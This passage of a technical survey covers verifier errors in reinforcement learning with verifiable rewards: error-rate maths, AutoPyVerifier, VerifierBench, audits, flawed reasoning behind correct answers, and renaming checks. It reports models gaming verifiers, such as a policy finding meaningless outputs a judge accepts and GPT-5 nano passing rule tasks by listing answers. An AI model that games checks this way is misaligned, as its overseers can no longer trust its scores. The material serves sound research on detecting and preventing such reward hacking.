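Suppose check *i* rejects a share *r*ᵢ of correct answers and accepts a share *f*ᵢ of wrong ones. If the errors are independent and all *k* checks must pass, then

false-reject rate = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₖ)

false-accept rate = *f*₁ · *f*₂ · … · *f*ₖ

If an answer must pass five checks that err independently, and each check rejects 3% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones, the combination rejects 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, of correct answers and accepts 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of wrong ones. Accepting an answer when it passes any one check produces fewer false rejects but more false accepts.

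Independence matters most for the false accepts. If the five checks are not independent, together they reject between 3% and 15% of correct answers, depending on how much their rejections overlap, and their joint false-accept rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. Mistakes that pass one check often pass others too. For example, a model that leaves out the service time at the desk still gives a well-formed answer with the right direction, so only the numeric check can catch the mistake. Model judges also share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

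The probability that an accepted answer is correct also depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 57 correct ones and 4 incorrect ones, so its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 57/61, or about 93%. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, is 95%. The table applies the same checker to models of different accuracy.

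| Answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 33% |
| 60% | 93% | 8% |
| 20% | 70% | 1% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.3% |

On the hardest questions, two thirds of the answers the checker accepts are wrong, so a precision figure from an easy benchmark doesn't carry over to a hard one. For the model that is right 60% of the time, requiring a second, independent check with the same error rates would raise precision from 93% to 99%, but the two checks together would reject almost 10% of correct answers.

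The calculation also works in reverse. If the error rates are known, the model's true accuracy is

(share accepted − false-accept rate) ÷ (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

With 61% of answers accepted, this gives (0.61 − 0.10)/0.85, or 60%.

### A three-stage verifier for physics answers

Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, built a staged verifier for models that answer physics questions about images. The model has to write a JSON description of the initial state, the change, the resulting state and its answer. The verifier then works through three stages:

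1. **Schema.** Does the description fit the schema? If not, the verifier skips the other stages.
2. **State.** Does every force act on an object that the description lists? Do any relations conflict, such as one object being both above and below another? Are masses, temperatures and speeds physically possible, and does gravity point down? Where reference values exist, the model's values must be within 1% of them.
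3. **Transition.** Does the stated change go in the same direction as the force, and does the resulting state agree with it? Are "before" and "after" the right way round? Does the answer fit the description?

Some of these tests are crude. The verifier identifies directions by keyword, with "accelerates" on the positive list and "leftward" on the negative one, so the phrase "accelerates leftward" matches both lists. It flags a numeric answer only if it differs from the value in the description by a factor of more than 100.

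Two people with a background in physics checked 400 descriptions without seeing the verifier's labels. For errors in the initial state, the labels had a precision of 0.85 (the share of reported errors that the reviewers confirmed) and a recall of 0.79 (the share of errors found by the reviewers that the verifier also reported). For errors in the transition, precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.75. The verifier was less accurate on errors of unit and scale, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.64, and Bourigault excludes these errors from the main results. The verifier abstained on 7.2% of descriptions, mostly because the problem didn't specify friction or elasticity.

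Bourigault then added a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and reported an error whenever either the rules or the judge found one. On the answers of four models to 194 questions, the rules alone produced 120 error labels and the combination produced 813. According to Bourigault, the combination finds more of the real errors but is less precise. The human review has no separate figures for the rules and the combination, so we can't tell how many of the 693 additional labels were correct. The rules alone missed many of the mistakes that Bourigault inserted into descriptions, catching 45% of some kinds and 17% of others.

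The same results are also combined into a weighted score, used to pick the best of several descriptions by the same model. A description gets 1 point for a valid schema and 2 each for a valid state, a valid transition and an answer that fits. Each abstention adds half a point, and each error label subtracts half a point. A fully valid description scores 7, one whose transition the verifier can't check scores 5.5, and one with a single transition error scores 4.5. Choosing the best of eight raised the share of valid descriptions by 3 to 7 percentage points. Since the same verifier was used to choose the descriptions and to measure their validity, some of this gain may come from descriptions with errors it misses.

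### AutoPyVerifier: searching for a set of checks

Writing such rules by hand takes expert time for every new kind of task. AutoPyVerifier (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka) uses a language model to write them instead. It starts with language-model answers that a benchmark has already marked right or wrong, and looks for a few short Python functions that reproduce those marks. By default, an answer has to pass all the functions.

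The language model first writes several candidate sets. At each step, the program picks the set with the highest value of

F1 + α · exploration − β · number of functions + γ · feasibility

F1 combines precision and recall in one number. The exploration term favours sets that the search has rarely revised. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong answers, and 0 otherwise. The language model then reads examples of the set's false accepts and false rejects, diagnoses the causes and writes up to three revised sets. After 20 steps, the program returns the best set it has found, which had between one and six functions in every experiment.

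Five language models ran this search on answers from GPT-4.1. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied the same functions to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows some of the F1 scores before and after the search.

| Benchmark | Model that wrote the checks | GPT-4.1 answers: before | after | Flash-Lite answers: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
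| Function calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 23.7 | 74.3 |
| Function calls | GPT-5.4 mini | 27.7 | 62.4 | 49.7 | 46.1 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Following instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 25.1 | 79.5 |

Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the search raised F1 by an average of 25 points on GPT-4.1's answers and 18 on Flash-Lite's. F1 did not improve in one combination on GPT-4.1's answers and in four on Flash-Lite's.

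The scores for GPT-4.1 are probably too high, because they come from the same answers that guided the search. Flash-Lite's answers are new, but the questions are the same, so neither test shows how well the functions would work on new questions.

Some of the starting scores were also very low. The scores appear to be macro-F1, which averages the F1 for right and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 got 36.7% of the mathematics questions right, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have a macro-F1 of 38.8, which is exactly where three of the five models started. Haiku's 37.8 on programming is also within rounding of the score for rejecting every program, which suggests that its search never improved on that strategy.

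The functions are fixed code, but a language model first extracts the values they examine, such as the final answer or the equations. An extraction error can change the verdict even if the code is correct.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also gave GPT-4.1 the best functions as tools and told it to test a draft before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on instruction following, where the model can see from a failed check what to fix, and from 61.7% to 63.3% on function calls.

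### VerifierBench: generated verifiers on hidden cases

AutoPyVerifier needs answers that someone has already marked. VerifierBench, by Yin and colleagues, is a harder test in which an AI agent gets only a task's instructions and environment, and has to write a verifier for other agents' solutions. Its 222 tasks involve calling functions, changing the state of a system such as a bank's database, or repairing software. The benchmark tests the finished verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions. The 1,566 valid ones include alternative ways of doing the task, and the 3,427 invalid ones include partial solutions, near misses and attempts to cheat.

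All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. The score in the table is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

| Model that wrote the verifiers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
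|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The surrounding software matters too. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2, the highest result of all, when it ran in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

Most false rejects come from verifiers that reject everything. In records for nine of the models, these verifiers caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejects. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, they made up about a third of its verifiers. Such a verifier gets a perfect score on a test that contains only invalid solutions.

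To find the cause, Yin and colleagues read the code of selected verifiers. One task was to process a customer's request for a credit card. The agent wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless one that looks up past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the test used that tool, so the verifier rejected them all. The agent's own test solution didn't use the tool, and the agent ran out of permitted test runs before it got that solution to pass.

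In other cases, the agent's test solution passed, but it didn't use the feature that the verifier wrongly prohibited. More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing every condition in the verifier back to the instructions and testing solutions that vary whatever the instructions leave open. They haven't measured how well this works.

Human-written verifiers have faults too. Yin and colleagues collected 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of defects in the original benchmarks. In 35 of those 45, the checker counted skipped tests as passed.

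### Fixed rules compared with model judges

Gupta and Joshi surveyed work on verifier errors in October 2026. In mathematics, rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. An answer that passed was therefore almost certainly right, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the checkers rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

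*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the source of many of these figures, compared checkers' verdicts with labels from GPT-4o. People who reviewed 1,000 of the labels almost always agreed with them. The checkers' recall was lower on answers from stronger models. These models solve harder questions, whose answers are longer and can take more forms. A checker that works well today may therefore reject more correct answers from a later, stronger model.

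Gupta and Joshi's survey also includes these error rates:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH problems | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as verifier, MATH problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The first two rows fit the common view that rules reject too much and judges accept too much. The reward model and many checking programs are exceptions. Unit tests for code, for example, usually accept too much. When researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. But 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective because they rejected the known correct repair.

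Whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on how its rule relates to correctness. An answer that matches the key is normally right, but a correct answer in a different form may not match, so answer-key checkers mainly make false rejects, like the ones Xin found when a full stop followed a fraction. A correct program should pass its unit tests, but a wrong program can also pass a few tests, so unit tests mainly make false accepts. They make false rejects when they require something the task doesn't, such as a particular way of repairing the fault. Before choosing a checker, developers can ask whether a correct answer could fail it and whether a wrong one could pass.

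Huang and colleagues ran the rule-based checker first and sent only the answers it rejected to a small model judge. This raised recall by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%. A model trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines the two differently. It uses a model's graded scores but anchors them to the rule's verdict. Its examples show why neither is enough alone. A strict checker rejected "f(x) = 2x" only because the answer was in a box, while the model judge o3 gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions.

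Judges can do better than these rates suggest when deciding whether to release individual answers. In the comparison with Vouch, stronger judges tied with the executable tests.

### Random errors in training

In training, an error affects what the model learns as well as its score. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer earns 1 − *r* on average, where *r* is the false-reject rate, and a wrong one earns *f*, the false-accept rate. The difference between them is

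*J* = 1 − *f* − *r*

Group relative policy optimisation subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference matters. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.) A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.85, so the signal is 85% as strong as with a perfect verifier. *J* is also the denominator in the formula for true accuracy above, because errors shrink the measured difference between models in an evaluation by the same factor.

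*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training when the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right. When *J* is positive, wrong answers disappear, and the errors mainly slow this down. When *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and when *J* is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a *J* of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though *J* was 0.4. In practice, training also stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse final model.

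*J* is also averaged over tasks. VerifierBench's score is *J* times 100, so GPT-6 Astra's verifiers average a *J* of about 0.62. If a third of those verifiers reject everything, a model in training would learn nothing from their tasks and get a strong signal from most of the others.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH problems even when its rewards were completely random (*J* = 0). It may have seen the problems before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of each problem's text. Other researchers attribute the gain to the training algorithm or to the model's existing skill, and the cause is still unsettled.

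### False accepts that a model can learn to produce

If a verifier always accepts wrong answers with a certain feature, training rewards that feature, and the false-accept rate rises as the model produces it more often. The rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Random errors don't have this effect, because a model can't learn to cause them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect verifier for sums with decimals. Moderate random errors delayed learning. So did systematic false rejects, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejected. Even a verifier that at first rejected almost every correct answer only delayed learning. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model can learn nothing there.

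Systematic false accepts did more damage, and the amount depended on whether the rewarded feature tended to accompany sound or poor working. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect verifier. It stalled at 64.3% when the feature tended to accompany sound working, because nearly every answer earned the reward, which left no signal for further improvement. It fell to 0.6% when the feature tended to accompany poor working, which training then reinforced.

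A numeric tolerance can cause the same problem. Egashira and colleagues tested verifiers that accepted any answer within a relative error of 10% or 100%. By about step 50, almost every answer was within the band, and learning stalled. They then had the verifier accept errors on only one side of the correct value. This version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, probably because it trained the model to answer too high or too low. The 10% and 100% limits are wider than the 1% and 5% bands discussed earlier, and a rough estimate is enough to meet them, so the experiment doesn't show that a 5% band would stall training on harder problems.

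Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps largely prevented the stall. Preventing a collapse required it every second step.

Verifiers with naturally occurring faults give mixed results. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems with weak tests. On average, false accepts did not become more common. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. But close to half of the reward that only the weak tests would have given went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated on certain tasks, which could be identified in advance by inspecting the tests. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false accepts.

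Model judges carry more risk. Huang and colleagues trained their small judge further, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers but made it a worse source of rewards than the original judge. After about 450 steps, its rewards rose sharply while the true quality of the answers fell, because the model being trained on these rewards had found meaningless responses that the judge accepted. A judge that gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning did not have this problem.

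High recall isn't enough either. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write programs, with a smaller and a larger model as judges. The smaller judge had slightly higher recall but lower precision. Gupta and Joshi report a best reward of 0.704 with the smaller judge and 0.871 with the larger one. The judges differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the smaller judge's false accepts caused the lower reward.

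### Why training needs audits

Rewards can rise because a model is improving or because the verifier is accepting more of its wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record, which contains every question, answer and verdict and everything computed from them, is not enough to distinguish the two.

Their proof compares two situations with the same verifier, one where every answer it accepts is right and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training is the same and leaves the same kind of record. An alarm based on that record would therefore go off equally often in both, which makes it useless for detecting the errors.

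For example, at the service desk with 9.8 arrivals an hour, a 5% tolerance band accepts both 5 hours and 4.9 hours. The record shows a reward of 1 for each answer, but not whether 4.9 came from harmless rounding or from leaving out the service time.

The same argument rules out any guaranteed remedy that uses only the record. Swapping the right and wrong answers among those accepted would leave the record unchanged, so an adjustment that made wrong answers rarer before the swap would make right answers rarer after it. The proof concerns guarantees, so a monitor could still succeed with other information, such as what mistakes look like.

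An audit supplies that information by finding out whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust the training. Since

share accepted = share correct + share accepted but wrong

they push the model away from the wrong answers that the audits found, and remove the part of the push that would change the total share accepted. To a first approximation, each reduction in accepted errors then adds an equal share of correct answers.

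One experiment used a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, and a verifier that checked only part of each answer. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% when audits covered every accepted answer and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter of them.

The experiment made the errors unusually easy to learn, because the starting model had already been trained on them and each question included a hint that led to one. The audits were also always right. The theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but rule-based checkers often do. These limits affect how well the adjustment would work elsewhere, but the proof that accepted errors can't be detected from the record doesn't depend on the experiment.

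Audits can also estimate the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 300 accepted answers, chosen at random, all turn out to be right, that share is probably below 1%. The estimate applies only to the model at that stage of training, so the audit needs repeating. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

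## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

Suppose a model calculates the time customers spend at the service desk as five times the average service time, however busy the desk is. With a clerk who serves 10 customers an hour, the average service takes 6 minutes, so the model correctly answers 30 minutes. With the faster clerk, the average service takes 5 minutes, and the model answers "25, minutes, falls". The correct time is 15 minutes. The model passes the schema check, the numeric check on the original question and the direction check, and fails only the numeric check on the changed question.

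The belief works at the original desk because the mean time in the system can also be written as

1/(μ − λ) = (1/μ) ÷ (1 − λ/μ)

which is the mean service time divided by the share of time in which the clerk is idle. The original clerk is idle 20% of the time, so customers really do spend five service times there. The faster clerk is idle a third of the time, and customers spend only three.

### Five routes to a right answer

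| Route | Example | Would new numbers expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that cancel | To find 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12, although 80 × 0.2 is 16 | Usually |
| Recall | A model solves its equation, gets −827, and gives the correct 73 in the next step | Yes, unless it has also memorised the new answer |
| Guessing among few options | A model picks "rises" or "falls" at random | Over several questions |
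| A shortcut that works only for the given inputs | A model finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, and both are 4π | Only if the new inputs break the shortcut |
| Written reasoning that did not produce the answer | A model writes only "reasoning process here" before its answer | No, if the method it really uses is sound |

The percentage comes from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), the equation from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the circle from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the placeholder from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026).

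A wrong step doesn't always mean the answer came from wrong reasoning. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step against a supplied text, found that 49.5% of responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some of them, the model had ignored the text and used remembered facts that happened to match the answer key. In others, it corrected its mistake, which is a sound way to reach an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models don't use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. It also found signs that multiple-choice questions make it easier to be right after a mistake, because there are few options.

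### How common it is

Estimates vary widely, partly because the studies count different things. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tested the newest models in the table, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hard science and mathematics questions.

| Study | What it counted | Who judged the reasoning | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | Correct answers from two 4-billion-parameter models | Four people | 35% |
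| Wang and colleagues | All responses to 2,500 college-level questions | People | 17% |
| Advani | Correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Three language models | 50–69%, depending on the model |
| *Right Answer, Wrong Method* | Solutions from three leading models | Automatic flags, corrected using labels from PhD experts | About 22% in physics, 37% in mathematics and 38% in chemistry |

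Advani's rates are the highest and the least certain, ranging from 44% for Mistral 7B on school mathematics to 84% for Qwen2.5 7B on questions that combine facts from several texts. The three judges scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. One wrong step therefore fails an otherwise correct four-step solution (average 0.75) but not a six-step one (0.83), even if that step ruins the argument. The judges agreed fairly well with one another on 500 steps (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but this doesn't measure how well they would agree with people.

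A faulty answer key also distorts estimates of how often correct answers come from wrong reasoning, because sound reasoning won't normally lead to a wrong reference answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions, reports that a close review of 99 questions during its preparation found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

### Miracle Steps

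Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. They then gave it 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems. That share fell to 26.7% when the same attempt also had to contain reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged sound.

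The ordinary rate means little with so many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴).

The verified rate depends on Gemini, so Mang and colleagues had four people with advanced training in mathematics check 859 correct answers from four benchmarks. The annotators found flawed reasoning in 304. The share was 14% on MATH problems and 53% on olympiad problems. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304, but it flagged 93 answers that the annotators accepted, so about a quarter of its 388 flags were wrong by their standard. Wrong flags lower the verified rate, while missed flaws can raise it, because with hundreds of attempts at a problem, a single missed flaw can make the problem count as solved.

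Many of the 131 flaws that the annotators classified in this model's answers were gaps in the argument. In 34 cases the model hadn't checked a condition, such as whether *x* could be zero before dividing by it. In 21 it had generalised from a few cases, and in 18 it had assumed something without proof. Someone grading proofs would deduct points for all of these, but someone who needs only the number might not mind.

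Another 21 were what Mang and colleagues call Miracle Steps, where the right result suddenly appears after working that doesn't lead to it. To test whether the model was recalling these answers, they made it answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They think memorisation probably contributes but haven't proved it, since answers that are easy to guess would produce a similar pattern.

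Stronger models also reach correct answers by flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which their own model's reasoning had been flawed every time it answered correctly. Human reviewers found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Some of o4-mini's flaws may be missing steps rather than wrong ones, because its working was very brief.

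As a remedy, a second copy of the model was trained with a small judge that scored each solution from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme Gemini had written for that problem. The verified pass rate rose to 62.6%, and Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 in a larger automatic count. The check by human annotators suggests a smaller improvement. They found flaws in 152 of the first model's 403 correct answers (38%) and 153 of the second model's 457 (33%). The second model was right more often, and more of its remaining flaws were slips that didn't affect the result.

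### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Yu and colleagues asked whether a model's written reasoning has any influence on its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token and recorded *p*ₖ, the probability that the model then gives to its final answer after the first *k* tokens. With *T* tokens in all, the causal importance of the reasoning is

CIR = (1/*T*) · Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between probabilities that is zero when they are equal. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, every *p*ₖ is about the same and CIR is close to zero. CIR needs no judge, but it does need access to the model's probabilities.

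A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. The program deletes the answer from the text and asks GPT-4o mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the two replies agree. GPT-4.1 mini gave almost the same results on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.97. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning steps are correct.

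Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. They then repeated the training with a prompt that forced the model to answer at once. The model that answered at once was on average 5 points more accurate than the model that reasoned where both measures had ended up low, but 18 points less accurate where either was high. The placeholder in the table above, an extreme case, came from Llama 3.2 3B after training on a number puzzle called futoshiki. The model had copied it from its instructions.

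On the hardest MATH problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Models seem to keep useful reasoning when they need it to get the reward. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had been near zero, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05 when models first trained on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model.

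Outcome rewards may also improve reasoning. If sound reasoning nearly always earns the reward and a wrong method earns it with probability *q*, training favours sound reasoning as long as *q* is well below 1. If a shortcut works on every training question, *q* is 1 and the reward gives sound reasoning no advantage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training with outcome rewards encourages correct reasoning. It compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training, using an 8-billion-parameter judge to check the reasoning several times. Its theory covers the training questions and doesn't guarantee that the improvement carries over to others. Its claim is compatible with the results of Mang and colleagues, since reasoning can improve during training and still contain many flaws.

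### New numbers

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question with different inputs. The table shows the results of applying the five-service-times rule to the earlier what-if questions about the desk, with a 5% tolerance.

| Change | Rule's answer | Correct answer | Numeric check | Direction check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk serves 12 an hour | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | reject | accept |
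| 9 customers arrive an hour | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | reject | reject |
| Both rates double | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | accept | accept |
| Both rates go up by one | 27.3 minutes | 30 minutes | reject | reject |
| The clerk calls the latest arrival first | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | accept | accept |

The rule also satisfies the three relations a tester could check without knowing the formula, so the choice of new inputs matters a great deal.

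A wrong method that passes each variant with probability *q* passes *k* independent variants with probability *q*ᵏ. Suppose the question writer picks the share of time the clerk is busy at random between 50% and 95%. The rule is within 5% of the correct answer only if that share is between 79% and 81%, so *q* is 2/45, or about 4%, and the rule passes two variants only 0.2% of the time. But if the writer creates variants by scaling both rates together, the share stays at 80%, so *q* is 1 and the rule passes every variant.

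Using an average *q* hides this problem. If half of all wrong methods pass every variant of a question and the other half pass none, the average *q* is 0.5. The formula then predicts that 3% of wrong methods pass five variants, when half of them actually do.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) shows that extra versions of a question can add little information. It has 100 templates for school mathematics questions, each with 20 versions that differ in names, numbers and context. The resulting 2,000 questions per language measure a model's accuracy only about as precisely as 213 questions from separate templates would. Changing a question's structure as well as its numbers should make the versions more independent. Question writers can also look for shortcuts in advance, as the Sim2Reason filter does by dropping questions that can be answered equally well from a simplified scene.

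Strict scoring can penalize a model that reasons correctly but makes occasional calculation errors. *VAR-MATH* (2025) generates up to five variants of each problem and, under its strict score, counts the problem as solved only if the model solves them all. A model with a sound method that makes a calculation error on 5% of variants would pass all five only 77% of the time.

When a model answers with a program instead of a number, the same code runs on every variant, so the model can't introduce new slips between them. In *DCP-Bench-Open* (2025), models write programs for problems such as arranging items under constraints, and the benchmark runs each program on hidden data. Of 23 problems with more than one dataset, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder each solved 16 on the data shown in the prompt but only 11 on all the data. In the service-desk example, a model could supply a formula for the mean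 time, and a program could then compare 5/μ with 1/(μ − λ) at a thousand settings.

### Intermediate values

A verifier can also check intermediate values. In the percentage example, a calculator would reject the line "80 × 0.2 = 12". Errors that cancel are the easiest to catch this way, because at least one of them usually leaves a wrong value in the working.

But the five-service-times rule would pass. It implies a wait of four service times, or 24 minutes, before a service of 6 minutes, and both values are correct at the original desk. Checking intermediate values exposes a wrong method only if the method gets at least one of them wrong, so these checks work best alongside new inputs. They can also reject sound solutions. A solution that uses 1/(μ − λ) doesn't need the number of people present, so it would fail a verifier that requires that number in the working. Asking for the number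 in a separate field avoids this, but the model may then fill in the field without using the number in its reasoning.

### Equivalent restatements

Restating a question without changing its logic tests whether the answer depends on wording or names. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved at least one paraphrase for 53% of the problems but all three for only 26%. After training, the figures were 89% and 84%. DSMath-7B, another model in the study, was still at 45% and 20% after training. The five-service-times rule would pass this test because it gives 30 minutes however the question is worded.

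Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, use restatements to catch a particular shortcut. Each task describes some trains and labels each one as eastbound or not. The model has to find a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". An ordinary verifier runs the rule on the trains and compares the results with the labels, so a model can pass by listing the answers ("train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound") or by writing a rule that names particular cars.

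The remedy is to rename every train and car and run the same output again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. The table gives results for the 250 hardest tasks. The last column adds together the real rules and the shortcuts, which is the score the ordinary verifier would have reported.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Accepted by the ordinary verifier |
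|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The ordinary verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, although it found a real rule for only 3% of the tasks.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR used the shortcut, but some models trained with RLVR, such as OLMo 3 32B, didn't use it either. The classification is an assumption for the OpenAI models. A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming verifier. The rewards under the two checks separated at around step 250 for the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap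 stayed near zero for the other copy.

Renaming adds little work because it needs no second answer from the model and no judge. It works only if the answer is a rule or a program, since a number such as 30 contains no names to change. It also can't detect a rule that fits the given trains by coincidence, which requires new trains, because the renamed trains have the same cars in the same colours. Helff and colleagues tested only this kind of task, so it is unknown how often models use comparable shortcuts elsewhere.

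### Counterfactual changes checked by a solver

*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) generates small sets of rules and uses a program to work out what follows from them. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, people on an emergency rescue may, and the rescue rule takes priority. Alice is an apprentice on a rescue, so she may enter. Deleting the priority leaves the conflict unresolved, deleting the fact that Alice is on a rescue means she may not enter, and adding an irrelevant fact changes nothing.

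A model could guess correctly among so few possible answers, so the benchmark also includes proof and falsification tasks. In a proof, the model names the deciding rule and the one it overrides. In a falsification, it explains what is wrong with a proposed answer or proof. The solver supplies the reference for each, so grading doesn't require a model judge. Zhang trained copies of a small model on different combinations of these tasks. The results below are in percent.

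| Training targets | Answers right | Proofs right | Falsifications right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Answers and proofs | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Answers, proofs and falsifications | 98 | 97 | 95 |

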